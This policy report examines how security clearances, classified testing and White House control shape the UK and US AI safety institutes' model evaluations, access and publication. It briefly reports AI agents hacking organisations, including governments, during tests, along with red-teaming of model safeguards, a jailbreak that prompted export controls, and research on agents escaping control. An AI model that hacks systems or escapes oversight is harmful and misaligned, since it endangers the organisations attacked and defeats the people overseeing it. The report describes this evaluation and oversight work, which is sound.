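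### Is clearance the main barrier to hiring?

The Performance Accountability Council says that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work because of the vetting experience. It does not say how many, and it is describing the whole federal workforce, where even clerical staff are vetted. The Council also runs the reform programme meant to fix the problem, which gives it a reason to make the old system look bad.

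The British government has offered no comparable assessment. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked how vetting delays were affecting recruitment and projects across departments and national security agencies. Jarvis replied that UKSV had met its targets since April 2024. That doesn't answer the question, because a department could lose candidates to delays even when vetting meets its targets.

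Pay is probably a bigger obstacle than clearance for most of AISI's technical posts. Many of these posts need no clearance, or only one that AISI will sponsor, but all of them pay far less than the leading companies do. The AISI employees who told The New York Times about offers they had refused had joined despite the lower pay. Interviews with staff leave out both the researchers who stayed at a company because of the salary and those who gave up over vetting, so they can't show which group is larger.

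Location further reduces the pool of candidates. AISI staff can work from central London or one of six other British cities, and occasionally from abroad. A researcher settled in San Francisco with a partner and children would have to move to Britain, which would rule out the job for some people regardless of pay or vetting. CAISI has an advantage here for Americans, since at least one of its posts could be based in San Francisco.

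Slow recruitment was a serious enough problem that AISI sought its exceptions from the Civil Service Commission. Even a 25-day SC check is too slow for people used to starting a job about a week after applying, and it comes after a selection process that, for technical applicants, involves one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. AISI's request to the Commission is good evidence that competition rules were hindering its hiring, but the exceptions left vetting unchanged, so the request doesn't show that vetting was harmless.

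The claim is too broad. It is right about CAISI's cyber post, where the clearance comes before every other qualification. For CAISI's other posts, the larger barrier is citizenship, which would remain even if the jobs involved no secrets. For AISI's SC posts, the larger barrier is residence, and a minister could relax that condition far more easily than match a company's salaries.

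## Which work needs cleared staff, and which does not?

Uncleared staff can do most of the work the two institutes describe publicly. They can write questions from published science, build the software that puts those questions to a model, score the answers and study why a model departs from its instructions. An institute needs cleared staff when a test draws on intelligence about real attackers, when the correct answers are classified, or when staff must compare the results with what the intelligence agencies know.

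A single project often includes both open and secret work. Staff must choose a threat to test for, write the tasks, run the model, grade its output and explain the findings to officials. Intelligence usually matters most in choosing the threat and explaining the findings, and the people who build and run the tests may never see it. Tests about nuclear weapons are the main exception, because their questions and answers can be secret too.

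| Kind of work | What uncleared staff can do | What may need a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Build practice networks, run models against them, score the results | Match tests to the methods of real hostile groups; copy sensitive real systems |
| Chemistry and biology | Write questions from published science, build software, do the statistics | Compare results with intelligence on who is seeking weapons |
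| Nuclear weapons | Very little | Write, run and grade the tests |
| Safeguards | Try to get past a model's refusals and count the successes | Judge a dangerous answer when the correct one is secret |
| General capability | Almost everything | Use intelligence on foreign AI projects |
| Whether models follow human intent | Almost everything | Investigate incidents that involve sensitive government systems |

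Neither government publishes a list like this, so the table is based on job adverts, agreements with companies and published tests. The right-hand column is partly inference, because the institutes rarely say which step of a project requires a clearance.

### Cyber

Researchers can test whether a model can hack by building a practice network with invented machines and planted weaknesses, then letting the model attack it. None of this requires secret material, but it is hard to know whether the practice network resembles anything a real attacker would face.

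In its advert for a cleared cyber expert at CAISI, NIST asked for someone to check that tests use "realistic cyber targets" and fit the needs of other agencies. Applicants for the higher of the post's two grades needed experience of explaining the "so what" of technical findings. NIST listed building test software under the Frontier Assessment post instead, and mentioned no clearance for that post. One cleared person may therefore be able to connect a largely uncleared team to classified intelligence, although NIST has not said how many of CAISI's cyber staff hold clearances.

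Suppose an intelligence report describes a hostile group that keeps failing to move from one office computer to the next. A cleared expert could ask her uncleared colleagues to add more tests of that step without telling them why. They would build the tests on an ordinary practice network, and she would compare the results with the report in a classified environment. However, because her colleagues aren't allowed to see the report, they can't check her reasoning, even though they are the people most likely to notice if she has misread a technical detail.

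In Britain, the institute's main partner on hacking is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* describes AISI's scientists as building on the centre's expertise. The NCSC gives public advice on computer security, but it is part of GCHQ, so it can also draw on secret intelligence. AISI staff could discuss a published software flaw with the NCSC without any clearance, but could need SC to discuss secret intelligence in the same meeting.

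Some cyber results are sensitive only for a while. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre had run internal hackathons in which frontier AI found more than 400 software flaws in public-sector computer systems. Officials then fixed the flaws. A list of them would be very useful to an attacker before the repairs, but much less useful afterwards. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Faster repairs shorten the period in which officials need to restrict who can read such a list.

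### Chemistry and biology

CAISI's biology post is mostly ordinary research. NIST advertised for a specialist to assemble data, adapt models, write software for running large numbers of tests, and work with biologists, machine-learning researchers and policy staff. A university scientist could do all of this with published data. The duty closest to secret work is analysing what a model's abilities mean for national security, and even that can start from public knowledge.

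The intelligence agencies can add information about people. Answering questions after a speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had found them hard to obtain. He distinguished two dangers, that AI might pass dangerous knowledge to people who lack it and that it might help create new disease-causing organisms. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying in the speech itself that AI's effect on biological weapons was the form of misuse to which he would "attach greatest weight", though it was "not yet realised".

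An uncleared biologist can test a model for both abilities, but she can't tell from her results whether anybody is trying to use them, which group is closest to success or what that group still lacks. MI5 may know these things, but it can't work out from an informant's report how well the newest model answers questions about viruses. Assessing the risk requires both kinds of information, so somebody with a clearance has to read the open test results alongside the secret reports.

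This may explain why AISI wanted the programme manager for its chemistry and biology work to have SC, and possibly DV, even though much of the team's research could continue on ordinary computers. The older advert for a technical lead required DV, which suggests that the institute also wanted at least one senior scientist to be able to read the secret material directly.

### Safeguards

Staff can test a model's safeguards without clearance as long as public knowledge is enough to recognise a dangerous answer. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Testers try to get round them and record how often they succeed. AISI's red team, led by an American, does this kind of testing on safeguards against help with biological weapons and hacking.

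Other tests use models with reduced or removed safeguards, which developers "frequently" give CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers do this because when a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered.

A model without safeguards is dangerous and a valuable commercial secret, but it is not automatically classified. NIST has not said that everyone who handles one needs a clearance. The main protections may be the company's contract, the institute's computer security and the ordinary checks on government employees. An uncleared researcher could therefore be given access to a model that would do more harm in the wrong hands than many SECRET documents.

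Technical methods can reduce how much an agency and a company need to trust each other. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. In general, such methods let one party run a test on another's system and receive only an agreed result. An agency could therefore test a company's model without revealing its questions or seeing the model's inner workings. However, a person who has to read and grade a secret answer would still need a clearance.

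### General capability and human intent

General measurement covers abilities such as writing software, solving mathematical problems and completing long tasks without help. It is the most open part of the institutes' work, because a method that hundreds of companies and agencies are supposed to adopt can't remain secret. AISI has published Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, for anyone to use or examine. CAISI asked the public to comment on its draft advice for automated benchmark tests, as Edwards reported. It also worked with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, on ways to evaluate AI systems.

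Test questions often have to stay private for a reason unrelated to national security. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so if the questions and answers are online, a model may score well because it was trained on them. Testers therefore leave some questions unpublished, and the staff who handle them must be discreet but don't need clearance.

Alignment research is similarly open. It covers why a model might pursue a goal its developers did not want, and how people could notice or prevent this. AISI's summer advert for researchers on controlling AI agents mentioned only BPSS and a preference for CTC eligibility. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 that pays outside researchers to work on the problem, which suggests that the research does not depend on secrets.

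The security agencies are nevertheless interested in AI alignment. In his speech, McCallum described the alignment problem as the risk posed by AI itself. He said that people had never faced an actor that could out-think them and that the question deserved the attention it was getting, "including in MI5". LBC does not report what MI5's staff were doing about it.

Secrecy is harder to avoid when a model has already misbehaved. Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 that AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents caused by AI agents, which are AI systems that can act by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine linked the plan to cases in which frontier models had hacked organisations, including governments, during tests. To understand such a case, investigators need the records of each step the agent took. If the agent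 entered a sensitive government network, those records may show how the network works and where it is weak. A researcher in an open laboratory who studies how agents escape control might then need SC to study the best real example.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US institute gets much of its access to secret knowledge by bringing in other agencies. It set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The name stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The institute chaired the group, whose first members came from four departments:

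- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the office responsible for the department's use of AI
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the Department of Health and Human Services, represented by the National Institutes of Health

The members were to contribute experts and facilities, develop new tests together and carry out joint assessments. Their subjects were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

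Most of these agencies already employed cleared specialists and had rooms and computers approved for secret work. The institute could therefore use knowledge that its own researchers didn't have, without first putting them all through vetting. The taskforce also gave AI companies a single point of contact. Without it, a company might have had to negotiate separately with the NSA, a weapons laboratory and a health agency about the same model.

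The taskforce's work is much harder to describe. In May 2026, NIST said that evaluators from across government regularly gave feedback through the taskforce, but it did not name the members or describe any tests they had carried out. The agencies that joined in 2024 may or may not still be members.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to test models before and after public release. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST was reportedly ordered to remove the announcement, but a press-release service kept a copy.

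Two provisions are relevant to clearances: the agreements "support testing in classified environments", and evaluators from other parts of government may take part in the tests. Edwards said these evaluators participate through the TRAINS taskforce. NIST said, a little more loosely, that they may join evaluations and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce, so an agency might do one without the other.

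Classified testing requires more from a company than ordinary testing. CAISI can test most models over the internet while they run on the company's own servers. For a classified test, CAISI and the company must settle who installs a copy on approved computers, who protects it and who deletes it. If the model stops working, an engineer from the company may need a clearance to enter the room. The company also has to accept that officials may find a fault and be unable to describe it fully.

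By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not released. NIST did not say how many, if any, took place in a classified environment. An agreement that supports classified testing shows that the parties have prepared for it, but not that they have done any or that the three companies have cleared any staff for it.

### Britain's agencies and MI5's new centre

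AISI's partnerships are more scattered and include the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which connects GCHQ and other government bodies with universities. That makes the laboratory a natural place for academics to work on problems that interest the intelligence agencies. Ministers have named AISI's partners but have not published how many people the partners lend to AISI or what clearances those people hold.

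The connection became more formal in October 2026, when McCallum announced in his speech that MI5 had created an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). According to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays a Politico report, the centre will combine the expertise of AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency and try to separate real threats from exaggeration. It is the third assessment centre MI5 has set up, after those for terrorism and for threats from hostile states.

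McCallum's reason for creating the centre was that different departments risked producing conflicting assessments of AI, and he wanted them to work from a shared one, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet that also drew on Politico. The centre will study emerging trends and help officials decide which threats matter most, but the government will decide how to respond. McCallum also said that MI5 teams that study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years were seeing those timescales shrink because of AI.

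Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported that the centre would produce "all-source" assessments, which combine public information with secret intelligence, and that MI5, GCHQ and MI6 work closely with AISI. This suggests that AISI's researchers find out what a model can do, and MI5 analysts combine this with what they know about the people who might use it.

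Information can enter a classified centre much more easily than it can leave. An uncleared researcher at AISI can send MI5 an OFFICIAL report on a model's biological abilities. MI5 may add two sentences from a secret source and produce a TOP SECRET assessment that the researcher can't read. She may never learn whether her test was useful or whether it missed MI5's main concern. Unless a cleared colleague can pass on guidance, the next test may repeat the mistake.

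Nationality could matter more at the centre than in AISI's own laboratory, because all posts in MI5 are reserved for UK nationals. The government has not said whether AISI staff will work at the centre in person, and secondments might come under different rules. But the American who leads AISI's red team could presumably contribute his results more easily than he could work there.

### A secret test with an open product

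The clearest public example of a divided process comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in April 2024. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, did not lead this work.

NNSA's specialists knew which answers would help someone build a weapon, but only Anthropic could change the model. Anthropic's researchers could not write hard questions about weapon design and mark the answers themselves, because they had no reliable answer key. US law also treats most information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a model that reasoned its way to a correct answer might have produced Restricted Data.

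Anthropic placed a version of Claude, its AI model, in a Top Secret environment where NNSA staff could question it, as Wired described in October 2025. The NNSA testers must have held clearances to work there, and those who used Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data in their questions would have needed a Q clearance. Anthropic has described the project without mentioning any cleared employees of its own. It may have had some, since somebody had to get the model running, but its wider research staff did not need to see the tests.

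The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is moving towards weapons. The list was controlled but not classified, so engineers at Anthropic and other companies could work with it. Anthropic worked with the NNSA and the national laboratories to turn the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025), Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests and that the company was already using it to monitor conversations with Claude.

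Such a filter should let through a student who asks how a reactor produces electricity and block someone who asks a series of questions about making a weapon. To tell them apart, Anthropic's engineers needed to know what to look for, but not which of Claude's answers had been correct or how close it had come to revealing something secret. The NNSA could keep that knowledge secret and still make the product safer.

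The secrecy makes the result hard for outsiders to judge. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Wired that if the model had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any would be little evidence of how thorough the NNSA's questions were. In her view, a classifier built on an inconclusive test would offer weak protection. The NNSA could answer her by publishing the questions and Claude's replies, but it has to keep those secret. Anthropic's 96 per cent figure doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures how well the classifier recognises the test conversations, not whether the indicators cover every route to a weapon.

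### DualChem, an open test for the government

CAISSI took a different approach to chemistry. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions on chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of a research agreement announced in February 2025, of a kind that lets a government laboratory and a company do research together.

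Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and government officials picked chemistry, according to Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy. Experts then assembled the benchmark's questions, which cover areas such as designing molecules and making substances, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark.

The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 per cent right. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she told FedScoop that the results did not show this pattern.

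Sehwag said the researchers wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. A score on a set of questions measures this only indirectly, because a novice may not know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or be able to carry out a correct one. Measuring it directly would require comparing novices who use a model with novices who don't.

FedScoop's account of how Scale built the benchmark mentions no classified material, secure facility or cleared staff. The experts could write and mark the questions from their own scientific knowledge, which is largely public. There is no public evidence that officials chose chemistry after reading secret intelligence about it, though they could have. The subject was already on the institute's unclassified list.

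DualChem's data are private too, but Fenkell said that Scale had held them back so that models could not have seen the questions before. A chemist working for Scale could therefore know the whole test without a clearance, and a clearance alone might not give an official access to it. In the NNSA's tests, the law restricts the answers themselves, so they would remain secret even if the tests were never used again.

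The two projects also differ in what outsiders can examine. Scale published average scores, described its method and reported an unwelcome finding about refusals. Anthropic could describe its classifier, but the public has no scores from the NNSA's tests of the model.

Fenkell said that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about. That is plausible for much of chemistry, biology and hacking, where a company can hire experts who learned their subject from unclassified sources. For nuclear weapons, Scale would first need question writers with the right clearance and an approved place for them to work.

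## Who decides what the institutes may publish or share with allies?

In Washington, the decision has moved from the institute's managers towards the White House and the security agencies. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though its staff kept testing them. Two anonymous former officials said that by November people at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. AISI's problem is access to models, since Britain has no major AI developer of its own. In September the US government reportedly asked two American companies to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. A British minister announced in October that testing had resumed, but gave no detailed terms.

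### The order and the memorandum of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, 60 days to design a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines which models qualify.

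Companies take part voluntarily. A participating company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and choose those partners together with officials. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence for new models.

The order does not mention CAISI. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the process. But the NSA director need not consult either of them before deciding that a model is covered. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, the White House added the commerce secretary only after a draft in May. That draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, which some people in the industry wanted to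 cut to 14.

Three days later Trump replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had made the institute the main point of contact for AI companies. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention the Commerce Department, NIST or CAISI. Trump told the NSA, the director of national intelligence and the Departments of War and Energy to form partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology. The partnerships may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems and help with vetting the companies' staff. The NSA and the director of national intelligence are also to write standard methods for testing AI, "at appropriate classification levels". The president's science adviser and the national cyber director will review the methods before any are published.

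The new memorandum leaves out CAISI partly because it mainly concerns AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves, and CAISI is not one of those agencies. But the memorandum also covers protecting AI companies from theft, and the 2025 AI Action Plan had given CAISI a part in that work. CAISI was still the main point of contact under Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2025 statement. However, it no longer had a presidential memorandum behind that role, and a secretary can withdraw his own instructions quite easily.

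### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The article also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI's staff continued to evaluate models internally and to work with other agencies. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

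All of this came from unnamed people. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Two unnamed sources later told Transformer that the testing was continuing, according to its July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The halt was not complete. In July CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, quoted the assessment in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. Citing reports, he complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out censorship and propaganda. The Action Plan had told CAISI to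 study both subjects and publish the results "as appropriate".

Officials may therefore have been stricter about American models than about Chinese ones, or they may have approved each publication separately. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed. The original reason for the halt also weakened when the 60 days in the executive order ended on 1 August, yet the Associated Press was still reporting in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

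The first written objection from Congress came from Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, who wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, on 26 June. He pointed out that CAISI's published research on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. A classified report could not do that for most companies. Budd asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA.

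### From a resignation to the White House

Chris Fall, CAISI's second director of the year, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned, but in his questions later in the letter he cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and his predecessor, Collin Burns, whom it had removed in April. For Fall, only the resignation is well established, and no public account fully explains it.

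Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the changes of director and the halt to publication. Ten days before Khanna's letter, five Democratic senators had asked six senior officials which agencies judged the risks of AI models, what part CAISI played, and whether independent experts could join the testing (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Like the House Democrats who had questioned NIST in February, they could not force anyone to answer. Democrats will gain that power in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that they had won majorities in both chambers and were planning to investigate AI companies and the administration.

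The institute's latest name seems to reflect Trump's choice of words more than any change in its work. Trump considers "artificial intelligence" an inaccurate term, and the tabloid site RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) refers to an executive order that told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead. NIST's long-standing page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026, and news reports were calling the institute CAISSI by 12 October.

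On that day the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (CNA carried a Reuters summary). The Information's source, an unnamed White House official, said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the institute. If so, the White House was helping to run it before Trump signed the June order.

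The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that people at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not name. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. The two reports could describe stages of one change or separate changes. Neither report establishes that the three officials have moved, or that anyone in the White House now approves CAISSI's findings.

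In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the government's work on AI. The force met AI companies in early December, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report. Under a voluntary accord they had signed in September, the companies promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have kept to the accord. It is still unclear how CAISSI's tests will fit with those of the auditors.

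### Is tighter control justified?

Officials have a good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed record of a successful test can guide an attacker. This is the most likely reason the benchmark must be classified, though the June order does not give one. Budd asked for publication but accepted much of the security argument, calling the NSA's expertise critical and warning that foreign states might steal American models or corrupt their training data.

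Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill that he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a week earlier. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine them, and could take 30 more. Its reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and a company would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release.

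The argument for moving the institute closer to the president is that it would gain influence. The Associated Press reported, without naming anyone who holds this view, that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June lend some support to the idea that evidence is of limited use to a government if the people who produced it don't take part in the decision. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to restrict it, but the tests had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders debated among themselves.

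Critics in research and civil-liberties groups object to the absence of an outside check and to the risk of political interference. Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes the first objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She argues that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. She proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on money from AI developers. The security agencies would still make the final decision.

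Liu's proposal is a strong reply to Gottheimer, because it keeps the results secret and still lets someone else examine them. She concedes that it would add time and cost. The public would also still not see the results. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* explains that only the companies taking part know the details of the framework that officials drew up under the June order. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, said "we wouldn't know" if companies were building models with harmful capabilities and governments were using them.

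The political objection would remain even if every result were public. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the American public. Other critics feared that officials might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that treating model safety as a national security matter drew attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. He wanted officials to explain their decisions in public. These are warnings about an arrangement that invites abuse, but none of the critics gave an example of an altered finding.

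The companies have a stake in this dispute. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's testing. CAISI cannot delay a product, while companies had reason to fear that security officials would call a model risky and slow its release. But OpenAI had also worked with CAISI, and Budd, who had no models to sell, reached a similar view of its staff. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned instead that overzealous testing could slow innovation whoever ran it.

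There would be much less disagreement if officials separated results that could help an attacker from those that could not. They could keep the method of a successful attack secret and still publish a general score, or state that a model had failed a test. CAISI and AISI did something like this with Kimi K3 in July. But unless someone outside the White House decided which results to keep secret, a White House official could misuse secrecy just as easily to avoid embarrassing a company.

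### The House bill

A law could make the institute harder to sideline. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for Republican Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026.

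Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise the sum to $100 million and another to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. Transformer explains the funding differently, citing a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million.

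Transformer put the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press put it at about eight times. The figures differ because Transformer counted half of a two-year, $10 million government loan in CAISI's income, while the Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

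Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expected the new money to let CAISI do slightly more of its present work, and do it slightly better. Transformer considered the legal status more valuable than the money, since it would give the centre some protection from political influence and help it attract skilled staff. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote business and may find safety results inconvenient. A move to the Department of War would presumably increase the centre's classified work.

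Legal status would not settle who approves publications. Neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentions a duty to publish in the bill, and the director of a centre made permanent by law could still take instructions from the White House. The bill's supporters will also have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

### How Washington restricted foreign access

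In June, the US government extended its control over access to models beyond its own institute. On 12 June, as the five U.S. Senate Democrats described in their letter, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so within hours it switched off both models for all users worldwide.

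The department had cited a security concern without saying what it was. Officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls four days later. In the same week, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios had requested the limit.

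The senators accepted that the security concern might have been real, but argued that allies and customers would turn to Chinese models if they couldn't predict when Washington might cut them off. They asked how the administration would avoid disrupting access for partner countries and for foreign employees it did not consider a risk.

AISI's difficulties began in September. Until then, the institute had regularly tested Anthropic's models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had credited it in their published safety documents with finding weaknesses. The table shows what is known about AISI's pre-release access to the main American models, based on Transformer and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

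| Model | Date | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Yes; Anthropic listed weaknesses AISI had found |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Yes; OpenAI listed weaknesses AISI had found |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld until a US review |

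AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the Mythos 5.1 and Astra entries in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. He wrote that Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, so the company had not singled out the British institute.

The entry for 22 September is less certain. Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share the new models until US authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that an unnamed British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. British spokespeople did not deny it and said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

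According to Bloomberg, the US wanted to make sure that models were secure before partners received them. A senior US official told Politico more bluntly that "they're American companies" and that Washington did this with every new frontier model. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release fits that claim only if US officials had finished their own review first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, had interpreted the early access in the June order as an exclusive first look for the US government. The order doesn't mention foreign testers, but officials could easily put the US government ahead of an ally in the same way.

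Accounts differ on how far the block went. Infosecurity Magazine said it covered every testing body outside the US, while Bloomberg reported a request about the British agency. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the loss of Mythos 5.1 to the White House's request, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. The Financial Times, citing British officials, had suggested that American technology companies were generally becoming more protectionist.

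Better clearances would not have let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, because the restriction was based on the organisation's country. It excluded British researchers whether they had Developed Vetting (DV) or had passed only basic checks, much like the NOFORN marking, which bars the release of documents to foreign nationals. AISI and its US counterpart also have an agreement to share research and testing, but an agreement between two government offices does not oblige a private company to provide a model, or the White House to allow it.

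### What Britain regained

Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute again had access to major US models before their release. The Telegraph, which broke the story, attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked.

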